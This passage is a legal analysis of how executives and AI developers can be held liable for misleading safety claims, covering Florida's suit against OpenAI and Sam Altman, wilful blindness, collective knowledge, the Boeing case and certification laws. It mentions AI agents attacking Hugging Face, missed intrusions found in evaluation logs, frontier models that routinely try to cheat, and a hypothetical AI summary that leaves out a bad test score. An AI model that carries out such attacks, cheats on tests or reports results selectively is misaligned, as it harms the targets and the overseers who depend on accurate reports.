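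A defendant who wilfully violates the Florida act owes up to $10,000 per violation. The act defines "wilful" more broadly than ordinary speech does, covering anyone who "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. This standard is lower than the reckless indifference that the FTC would have to show to make an individual pay. The state could argue that any careful chief executive would have realised a safety claim was misleading, so it would not need a message proving that Altman knew.

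The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. It might count each user who saw a misleading assurance, or count each assurance only once. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations, which came to $375 million at $5,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The same number at Florida's maximum would come to $750 million. A court could also set a much smaller penalty for an individual than for the company.

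The product-liability counts against Altman look weaker than the deception count. Strict product liability normally applies to those who make or sell a product, and ChatGPT is supplied by OpenAI, not by its chief executive. Negligence is a better fit because managers are liable for their own torts, but the state would still have to show that Altman personally owed a duty to the people who were harmed.

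### OpenAI's and Altman's answers

OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT is responsible for the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman had used the chatbot. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that the company also said it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In three separate suits over the shooting, OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a court in Florida's own case agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, the two product-liability counts would fail against both the company and Altman. The deception count would survive, since the Florida act covers services as well as goods.

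Altman's first defence concerns the court's jurisdiction over him. Tom's Hardware reports that every federal filing included a footnote stating that he was "not making a general appearance". A defendant who argues the merits of a case without such a reservation may be taken to have accepted the court's authority. The footnote allows Altman to argue later that a Florida court has no jurisdiction over him because he lives and works in California.

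This could be a strong defence. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court dismissed a negligence claim against the Texas-based chief executive of the company behind 7-Eleven, because he had acted outside Florida and on the company's behalf. The rule protects officers from defending themselves in every state where their company does business. Courts make an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. By leaving Altman out of the fraud count, Florida gave up its simplest way of using that exception. It can still argue that the deception count describes intentional conduct, because that count alleges that the defendants knew their statements were false, but the negligence count fits the exception badly.

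A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction would leave the allegations against Altman undecided, and he could still face them in a suit elsewhere. California would not have this problem because he lives there, but its suit appears to name only the company. Texas has named him but may face the same objection as Florida.

### From federal court back to Highlands County

Florida filed its case in a state court in Highlands County. OpenAI moved it to a federal court on 2 July 2026, arguing that the count about children's data depends on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law. Florida objected on 10 July, pointing out that the complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim and that the federal law is only one of several grounds for the state-law claims (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The state also accused OpenAI of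 trying to delay the case.

The federal court sent the case back to state court in September, about three months after Florida first filed it there, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. The judge found that the federal court did not have jurisdiction over the state consumer-protection claims merely because they involved a violation of federal law, and that federal law had not displaced those claims so completely as to turn them into federal ones. She did not rule on whether Altman or OpenAI deceived anyone. Florida has demanded a jury in the state court.

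On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. It would also forbid misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn of its shortcomings. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the proposed block on development as aimed at both Altman and the company.

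Naming Altman personally would matter mainly if he left OpenAI. An injunction against a company ordinarily binds its officers while they work there and know about it. An order against Altman himself could still apply if he founded another AI developer, much as the *Drizly* order applies to Rellas at later companies. He could also be punished for contempt of court if he disobeyed it.

The state based its request partly on statements by Altman and other industry leaders that AI was advancing so quickly that countries needed to cooperate on safety. The attorney general presented this as a plea for the government to "tie them to the mast". The motion also cites the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, who accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. This evidence is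 more relevant to whether OpenAI's models are dangerous than to whether consumers were misled, and a call for regulation is hardly an admission of breaking existing law.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company can argue that the pause makes an emergency order unnecessary. Florida can answer that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time. The narrower request, for an order against misleading statements, is easier to defend than a ban on developing models, because a ban would have a Florida state judge supervising research in California.

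News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on the injunction or on whether Altman must remain in the case. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight other states sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October. They made similar claims, alleging that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. A ruling in one of those cases on whether OpenAI's assurances were deceptive could influence the Florida court, but Florida would still have to prove Altman's part in those assurances and what he knew or should have known.

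## What a person must know and what a company is taken to know

Florida can obtain a penalty from Altman by showing that he knew or should have known that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. Carelessness alone is not enough to prove fraud or most crimes. When a claimant sues the company, the court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, because a company has no mind of its own. The result for a company can differ from the result for its employee. After the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the company admitted to a deception, but a jury acquitted the employee accused of carrying it out.

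### Knowledge, recklessness and wilful blindness

If the chief executive in the running example read a message giving the score of 14 before she approved the system card, she knew the score. But she might not have known that the card was misleading, for instance because a colleague had told her the second test was faulty. Scienter concerns her state of mind about the statement, so the claimant must prove more than that she knew the score.

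In securities cases, recklessness is usually enough. In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, quoted a common definition that requires both an extreme departure from ordinary care and a known or obvious danger. A person who knows facts that point to a risk cannot ignore them and then plead ignorance. The chief executive would probably be reckless if she heard that a second test had gone badly and approved the card without asking for the result.

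Recklessness is harder to prove in a criminal trial. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, according to an article on Mondaq. The prosecutors argued that Ford's executives had known about the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

Congress gave listed companies extra protection for predictions by requiring an investor who challenges a "forward-looking" statement to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. This would apply to "our next model will stay below the threshold" but not to "our model is below the threshold". Some statements describe the present and also make a prediction. Tellabs, which made telecoms equipment, told investors that one of its products was "still going strong", and the Seventh Circuit held that the part about current sales had no special protection. The same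 would be true of the part about current performance if a developer said its safeguards "continue to hold". The protection does not cover statements made in initial public offerings.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case (full text on FindLaw). The French company SEB had invented a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. He did not find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion.

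The Supreme Court required that a defendant both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. It considered the lower court's test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, too weak, but upheld the verdict because the evidence satisfied the stricter test. Pentalpha's chief executive had several US patents and knew that a fryer made for sale abroad would not usually carry US patent markings. The justices could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

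An AI executive could misuse an outside evaluator in the same way. If she strongly suspects that the model is above the threshold, commissions a review and withholds the second test's result from the reviewers, their favourable report will not protect her. Withholding the result would be some of the best evidence against her.

Courts have not put a figure on "high probability". An executive who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the second test crossed the threshold, and does not ask, may be reckless but is not wilfully blind. If she puts the chance at nine in ten, she meets the first condition for wilful blindness, but to meet the second she must also take some active step to avoid learning the result. The distinction between recklessness and wilful blindness matters mainly for crimes that require knowledge, such as lying to a federal agency, because recklessness is not enough to prove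 them.

Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, pointed out that someone can think a fact likely and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, since people may have good reasons for not wanting to know. A director of an AI developer might reasonably decline to read the details of a bioweapons test so that fewer people hold dangerous information, but that would be a poor reason for not asking whether the model crossed the threshold.

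### Messages, drafts and dashboards

The version history of the system card could show that the editor opened a draft with both results at 14:10 and deleted one of them at 14:20, which would establish that he had both in front of him. A message in which he told a colleague that the second score would delay the launch would help to establish why he deleted it. Records can also clear people. A meeting note from before publication that reads "second run invalid, tools misconfigured" supports an honest mistake, and is much stronger evidence than the same explanation offered after a lawsuit has begun.

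Access to a dashboard is weaker evidence of what an executive knew than it may seem. In *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, a pension fund had bought bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes. Many borrowers defaulted, and the fund alleged that Dynex and a subsidiary had misrepresented the cause by concealing how carelessly they had lent. It argued that executives had access to the loan-collection data. The court required the fund to identify specific reports or statements containing information that contradicted the companies' claims, and the fund had pointed only to raw data.

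By the same reasoning, a chief executive who can log in to a dashboard covering thousands of test runs does not necessarily know any particular score. An email sending her a link to the score, together with a record that she opened the page, would be much better evidence. The fund's theory of motive also failed. The fund argued that the companies wanted to keep appearing profitable, but the court had long held that almost every manager wants that. A chief executive who sold her own shares shortly after learning of the score would be easier to accuse, because she gained personally.

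Before investors can demand a company's internal files, they have to plead facts that make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation. If they cannot, the judge dismisses the case. This is one reason former employees and leaked messages are important in securities litigation.

### From one guilty employee to the company

Under the basic rule of American criminal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee, even a junior one, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, contrasts this with the narrower English rule, under which only senior managers' crimes count against the company.

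A harder case arises when several employees each know part of the truth. The leading decision is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena.

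The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide information among many people and should not escape liability just because no one person had enough of it to see what it meant.

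The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. There was, however, some evidence of individual guilt. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers had known a withdrawal was reportable and had deliberately not reported it because McDonough was "a good customer". The bank had also sent its branches a memo about combining transactions, and an auditor had discussed the subject with both head tellers.

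The judge treated intent separately from knowledge. The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully only if an employee had wilfully failed to file or the organisation had shown what she called flagrant indifference. Adding up facts was not enough by itself. She also let the jury consider how little the bank did after investigators contacted it, as evidence of its earlier attitude. A developer that learns in May that its card is misleading and leaves it online until November would create the same kind of evidence.

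### Why fraud cases are different

Courts are reluctant to combine what different employees knew to show that a company committed fraud. In the Tellabs case, Judge Posner imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates a company's earnings and managers who carelessly pass the figure on to investors. The statement is false and the clerk made the mistake while doing his job, but nobody intended to deceive. Combining the clerk's error with the managers' announcement would give the company a state of mind that none of its employees had. The Seventh Circuit therefore looked at the state of mind of the people who made or approved the statement, or supplied information for it.

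Investors can still sue a company without naming the guilty person. Posner gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, an announcement that someone senior enough to know it was false must have approved. Tellabs had allegedly praised demand for its main product while shipping customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment they had not ordered. The court let the case proceed because it could hardly believe that no one in senior management knew. The Second Circuit accepted this reasoning in *Dynex* but dismissed the fund's complaint, with permission to refile, because the statements in that case were much less obviously false.

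Arnold & Porter's *Whose Mind Is It Anyway* (2010) reported that no federal appeals court had upheld a broad theory of collective scienter. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), which resembles a dispute over AI safety claims, an investor alleged that the makers of a surgical gown had overstated how well it protected against infection, although several employees knew of problems with it. The appeals court in New York rejected the fraud claim against the companies because the complaint did not connect those employees to the public statements. An AI evaluator who knows about a bad result is in much the same position as those employees if nobody can show that the result reached the people responsible for the system card.

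### The British rules

Under English law, a company could once be convicted of an ordinary crime only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed it, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains. In a large company, hardly anyone below the board met that test. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, printed in Better Regulation's *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies* (2023), changed the rule for listed economic crimes, including fraud. If a senior manager commits one of them within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation is guilty too.

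The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the rule to all criminal offences from 29 June 2026. Clyde & Co's *Shadow senior managers and apparent authority* (2026) stresses that good internal procedures are no defence. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone with a significant role in managing an organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them, though the 2023 act refers to the whole or a substantial part of those activities. The head of safety at an AI developer might well qualify, since testing and release decisions are a substantial part of what such a company does, but an editor in the communications department probably would not.

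A large organisation commits a separate offence if an employee, however junior, or another person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe notes that this puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. None of these rules makes an innocent manager guilty of a colleague's fraud.

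### Boeing and Mark Forkner

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, decided what training pilots needed for the new aircraft, and Boeing wanted to keep the training short because airlines pay for time in simulators.

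In January 2021 Boeing and the Justice Department agreed to defer a charge against the company of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group. They learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the group, and they did not correct what they had said. Neither the group's training report nor airlines' manuals mentioned MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

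To convict Boeing at trial, prosecutors would have had to prove that the two pilots knowingly agreed to obstruct the FAA by deceit, in the course of their work and partly for Boeing's benefit. They would not have had to prove that an executive was guilty, and the Justice Department said senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Because of Boeing's admission, prosecutors never had to prove the pilots' knowledge to a jury in the case against Boeing.

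Prosecutors had to prove knowledge in the case against Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. The judge dismissed two of the six counts before trial. The other four were for wire fraud, so the government had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner had knowingly taken part in a scheme to obtain the airlines' money by deception. Deceiving the regulator would not have been enough on its own. The best-known evidence was a message he sent to a colleague after a simulator session, saying he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

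That message suggests that Forkner's earlier statements were honest mistakes, but also that he had just realised they were wrong. Prosecutors argued that he then hid the truth. The defence replied that he had been describing a simulator that was not working properly, that Boeing's engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Prosecutors did not charge the other pilot.

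The acquittal does not prove that Boeing's admission was false, because the two cases concerned different offences with different victims, and a jury that has a reasonable doubt must acquit. But a company may accept a version of the facts for commercial reasons, so its admission is weak evidence of what an employee was thinking. The simulator defence has a parallel in AI testing, where a surprising score may come from a dangerous model or from a faulty test, such as one that let the model find the answers. A safety employee who writes "this can't be right" about a score of 14 may be alarmed by the model or suspicious of the software.

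In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of how the independent monitor would be chosen. The government then agreed to drop the prosecution in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 over the objections of many victims' families, although he thought the agreement did not serve the public interest. Neither Boeing nor either pilot was convicted.

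### Two gaps in the running example

In one version of this example, the editor cut the second result, a score of 14, to keep the launch on schedule, knowing that customers would be misled. In another version, nobody is dishonest. The evaluator knows about the 14 but never reads the finished card, and the safety lead assumes that her draft went out unchanged. The editor knows what the card contains but believes that the second test was a spoiled repeat of the first. The chief executive knows only about the first score, a 6.

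| Rule | The editor deceives customers to help the company | Nobody knows that the card misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Basic US criminal rule | The company is guilty of his crime | No crime that requires knowledge |
| Collective knowledge | The company is guilty of his crime | The company "knows", but wilfulness needs something more, such as flagrant indifference |
| US securities fraud | The company may be liable; the Seventh Circuit left the point open | No scienter |
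| British senior-manager rule | The company is not guilty if he is too junior | No underlying offence |
| British failure to prevent fraud | The company is guilty unless its procedures were reasonable | No underlying offence |
| California SB 53 | The company is probably liable | The company is liable unless the card was reasonable |

If nobody knows that the card is misleading, a prosecutor relying on collective knowledge could combine the evaluator's knowledge of the score with the editor's knowledge of the text. But the law would attribute that combined knowledge only to the company, so none of the five employees would be guilty of fraud.

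If the editor deliberately deceived customers, he is guilty, but the law does not attribute his knowledge to the chief executive and may not even attribute it to the company. Posner gave the example of an embezzler whose concealment makes his employer misstate its assets. The employer is not guilty of fraud, because the embezzler was not acting for it. The editor would be in a similar position if a customer had bribed him to get the model released.

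### The advantages of not knowing

Under these rules, an executive can sometimes reduce her risk of liability by learning less. Wilful blindness applies only if she already suspects the fact she is avoiding. If a chief executive decides in January to receive test results only as a recommendation on whether to release a model, she neither knows nor suspects that it scored badly in March. A claimant could call this arrangement reckless, but it also looks like ordinary delegation. British companies have a similar reason to leave awkward decisions to people too junior to count as senior managers, although the offence of failing to prevent fraud reduces the benefit.

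The legal advantage of not knowing is smaller than it first appears. Negligence claims, Florida's standard and SB 53 all cover people or companies that should have known, and some offences require no knowledge at all. Knowing about the score of 14 also does no harm to an executive who discloses it, but she is exposed to fraud claims if she knows the score and approves a statement that hides it. Ignorance most benefits someone who intends to publish the flattering number whatever the others are. An executive who reads the result, considers whether the test was sound and publishes both numbers with her reasons is much safer than one who arranged not to see it.

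### When an AI system writes the summary

Now suppose that an AI system runs both tests and drafts the card, which the safety lead approves. The system is instructed to report results under the standard configuration, so it reports the 6. The 14 stays in a log that no employee opens. The collective-knowledge doctrine then does not attribute knowledge of the 14 to the company, because it combines what employees know, and software is not an employee. Serious problems can go unnoticed in logs. According to Slabe, Anthropic reviewed its past evaluation runs after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and found three intrusions that it had missed.

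Slabe discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as an employee when a firm controls it and benefits from what it does. Slabe objects that the system would have no state of mind, so a court would have to infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be difficult to prove. He instead proposes a new offence for companies whose AI systems cause serious harm, with a defence of reasonable precautions. The offence would cover a cyberattack but not a misleading summary that harmed nobody.

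*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests examining a system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of the human choices behind them. This seems the more practical approach for test summaries. An instruction to leave out results that might delay the release would be nearly as damaging to its author as deleting them by hand. An instruction to use the standard configuration is ambiguous, and a claimant would want to know whether its author expected other configurations to give worse results.

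It is less clear whether the person who approves the summary is liable. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the liability of people who carry out tasks for an AI agent is likely to depend on what they know. On that view, a safety lead does not commit fraud if she believes the accurate-looking summary she approves. But Slabe also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that these models routinely try to cheat. Someone who knows this and approves summaries without ever opening a log takes a risk she understands, and at some point a court could call that reckless.

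A basic check would take little effort. The two tests produce 80 task logs, 40 from each. If the safety lead opened five at random, the chance that at least one came from the second test would be about 97%. She would then know about the second test and could ask for its score. If the card also claims that "our experts reviewed the results" when they read only the AI's summary, that claim may itself be a misrepresentation, and she would know it was wrong.

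AI systems can also make it harder for executives to explain why they didn't know something. A chief executive could ask one whether any test had exceeded the threshold and get an answer in seconds, even if the test results ran to thousands of pages. If the company keeps records of such exchanges, a claimant could obtain the question and the answer. Not asking would still not be wilful blindness unless she had reason to expect a bad answer and deliberately avoided it, but a jury would be less likely to believe that she couldn't have found out.

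## Liability that comes with a signature or a post

To hold an executive liable for fraud, a claimant has to show from messages and drafts who knew that a safety claim was misleading. Some laws make this easier by specifying in advance who is responsible. They may require a named person to sign a certification that a document is accurate, or they may attach duties to a post, so that whoever holds it is responsible for certain failures.

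| Rule | Person it singles out | Fault required | Maximum for that person | Does it cover AI safety claims now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley § 302 | Chief executive and finance chief of a listed company | Certificate is "based on the officer's knowledge" | Civil penalties | Yes, in annual and quarterly reports |
| Sarbanes-Oxley § 906 | The same two | Knowledge or wilfulness | 20 years and $5 million | Probably, in the same reports |
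| Federal perjury | Whoever swears or signs under penalty of perjury | Not believing the statement | 5 years | Only in sworn documents and testimony |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Anyone who lies to the federal government | Knowledge and wilfulness | Normally 5 years | Yes, in dealings with federal bodies |
| Responsible corporate officer (food and drug law) | Manager with power to prevent the offence | None | 1 year for a first offence | Only for AI sold as a medical device |
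| British Senior Managers Regime | Approved managers of financial firms | Failure to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine and a ban | Only inside financial firms |
| British Online Safety Act | Manager named to the regulator | Failure to take all reasonable steps | 2 years | Some chatbots, in answers to the regulator |
| Chinese data law | Persons directly in charge or directly responsible | Direct responsibility for the violation | 1 million yuan and a ban | Mainly by analogy |
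| Delaware duty of oversight | Officers and directors | Bad faith | Damages, paid to the company | Yes, if they ignore signs of unlawful claims |

### The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report. Each declares that, based on what they know, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. The certificate covers the whole report, including any passage about model safety. SpaceX already has to file these certificates, and Anthropic must do so now that it is listed. The act doesn't require anyone to certify a system card, but if an annual report repeats the card's claims, the certificate covers them.

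The reference to knowledge protects an honest officer who was misled. But both officers also certify that they have set up controls to bring material information to their attention. A chief executive who arranged to receive only a recommendation on each release, and no test results, might find it hard to certify this if the results were material to the business. Section 302 therefore reduces the advantage of not knowing. It carries no criminal penalty of its own, and the SEC usually enforces it in civil cases. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the SEC can sue an officer for certifying a false report as well as for failing to certify one.

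Section 906 adds criminal penalties for false certification. The same two officers must certify in writing that the report fully complies with the rules on periodic reports and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who does so knowing that this is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the officer acts wilfully. The statute does not explain the difference, though in criminal law "wilfully" often means knowing that the act is unlawful.

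If a report contains a misleading safety claim, a prosecutor would do better to argue that the report does not fully comply with SEC rules, which require companies to add any material information needed to keep a report from being misleading. Arguing that the report misstates the company's finances would be harder, because a safety claim is not obviously a financial statement. No prosecutor appears to have tried the compliance argument on a claim about AI safety.

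A signature also doesn't prove that the signer knew a statement was false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth and was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification, although five of his former finance chiefs testified against him. Nobody doubted that he had signed, but the prosecution had to prove that he knew the accounts were false. If the developer in the running example were publicly listed and its annual report said that the model was below the danger threshold, the chief executive's signature would make it very hard for her to deny being a maker of that statement. It would not show that she had seen the score of 14. The finance chief would also have to sign, probably without having looked at a cyberattack test, but the editor who cut the result would not.

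### Perjury and lying to the government

Under federal law, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating something material that they do not believe, either under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury. The maximum sentence is five years.

Perjury does not cover half-truths. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

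The chief executive in the running example would therefore not commit perjury by swearing that the model solved 6 of 40 tasks in the first test, even if she knew about the second test and meant to deceive. A perjury clause in an AI law would apply to her only if the certificate made her swear to something more, such as that the card omitted no result above the threshold. The certificate's wording can therefore matter more than the penalty. Section 302 addresses this by making officers certify that a report contains no misleading omissions as well as no false statements.

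The federal false statements offence, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies without an oath or a signature. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years, or eight in certain cases such as terrorism. A developer's employee who knows about the 14 but tells a federal testing body that no test exceeded the threshold could be guilty, even if the company gave the information voluntarily. The offence also covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, but courts generally require that the person had a legal duty to disclose it, so an employee who merely keeps quiet about the second test would have a much better defence.

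The section also covers investigations by congressional committees, and AI companies can expect more of those. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies, among others. A safety lead who helps prepare a written answer for a committee takes a personal risk if she knows the answer is false, even if a lawyer sends it in the company's name.

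### The safety certificate in SB 1047

California came close to creating a certificate specifically for frontier AI. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. An early version required developers to certify each year that they had complied. By April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explicitly put this certification "under penalty of perjury" and required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign it. The developer would submit it to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The bill would also have exempted developers from most of its duties if they determined that their model would not have hazardous capabilities, but they had to certify the basis for that conclusion, also under penalty of perjury.

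Opponents of the bill argued that this could send people to prison for honest mistakes. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, promoted the claim that developers might be jailed merely for failing to foresee how others would misuse their products. Others claimed that the Frontier Model Division would have police powers to jail people for AI research. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collects these claims along with Wiener's reply to Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, adding that harms caused by a model and wrong predictions about its performance were not perjury either.

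The text of the bill supports Wiener on most points. The certificate would have required a technology chief's signature, but none from ordinary engineers. Some of the confusion probably came from the word "developer", which most people take to mean a programmer but the bill used for whoever trained the model. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) points out that the definition included individuals. But Brookings puts the cost of training a covered model at more than $100 million, which no individual programmer could afford.

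Failing to foresee misuse is also different from swearing to something false. Under the bill that reached the governor, a developer that took too little care faced civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. For a model trained on $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million, then $60 million. As for police powers, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists the Frontier Model Division's tasks, including reviewing the certificates, advising the Attorney General on possible violations and issuing guidance.

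Wiener's reply slightly understated the risk. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood, although Brookings says that a conviction requires the signer to have known the statement was false. California courts still excuse people who honestly believed what they swore, even if the belief was unreasonable. A technology chief who read the safety staff's report, believed it and signed would have been safe. One who signed without reading anything and did not know whether the company had complied could have been convicted. Neither would have faced prison merely for failing to predict what hackers would do.

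The critics also had a fair point that competent engineers could disagree about whether a developer had met the standard being certified, which until August was "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. A signer who sincerely but wrongly certified that the standard was met would not commit perjury, but a prosecutor who found an email in which the signer expressed doubts could argue that the belief was not sincere. Brookings mentions warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause. Being charged is expensive and stressful even for a defendant who is acquitted.

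The perjury clause remained through several rewrites. It was still in the California Legislature's text after the bill adopted the term "limited duty exemption" for developers' release from most duties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* then proposed abolishing that exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028, and a later text from the California Legislature moved the start of yearly audits up to 2026. In August 2024 legislators removed the penalty of perjury, which, according to Brookings, left ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings expected little difference in practice, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are rarer still.

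The final version of the bill still required the technology chief or a more senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, now addressed to the Attorney General, describing how the signer had verified that the company complied. This description could have been more useful to a claimant than the perjury clause, because it would have recorded what the signer had and had not checked. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require such a statement.

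### Responsible corporate officers

Managers can be convicted under some American laws even if they signed nothing and knew nothing. The responsible corporate officer doctrine started with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or too weak. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority thought Congress had deliberately put the burden on people who could find out about such dangers, since consumers could not.

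*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it, but a second inspection found rodents again. A jury convicted Park and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. The prosecution did not have to show that he intended any harm or took part in the violation.

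Park's only real defence would have been that he was powerless to prevent the violation. A manager who raises this defence must produce some evidence, and the government must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Courts interpret the defence strictly. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds were getting at rice in a Hawaiian warehouse, and the company argued that it was still waiting for materials to build a wire cage. A federal appeals court refused to let the jury consider the defence because the problem was foreseeable and a cage was not a novel remedy.

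These penalties are usually small, but *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) shows that they can include prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a national salmonella outbreak. They pleaded guilty as responsible officers and said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and the appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. One judge in the majority relied on the trial judge's finding that the DeCosters had been negligent, so it is not quite settled whether a manager who took every reasonable precaution could go to prison.

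The doctrine applies only narrowly to AI safety claims. Under food and drug law, a medical device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular, and software for diagnosing or treating patients can be a device. If a developer sold its model as a diagnostic tool and the label left out a bad test result, its chief executive might be guilty of a misdemeanour without having seen the result. A general-purpose model not marketed for medical use is normally outside these rules. A court could not extend the doctrine to system cards on its own, because the doctrine depends on a statute that creates an offence without fault. Congress could pass such a statute, and the Clean Water Act already expressly covers responsible corporate officers.

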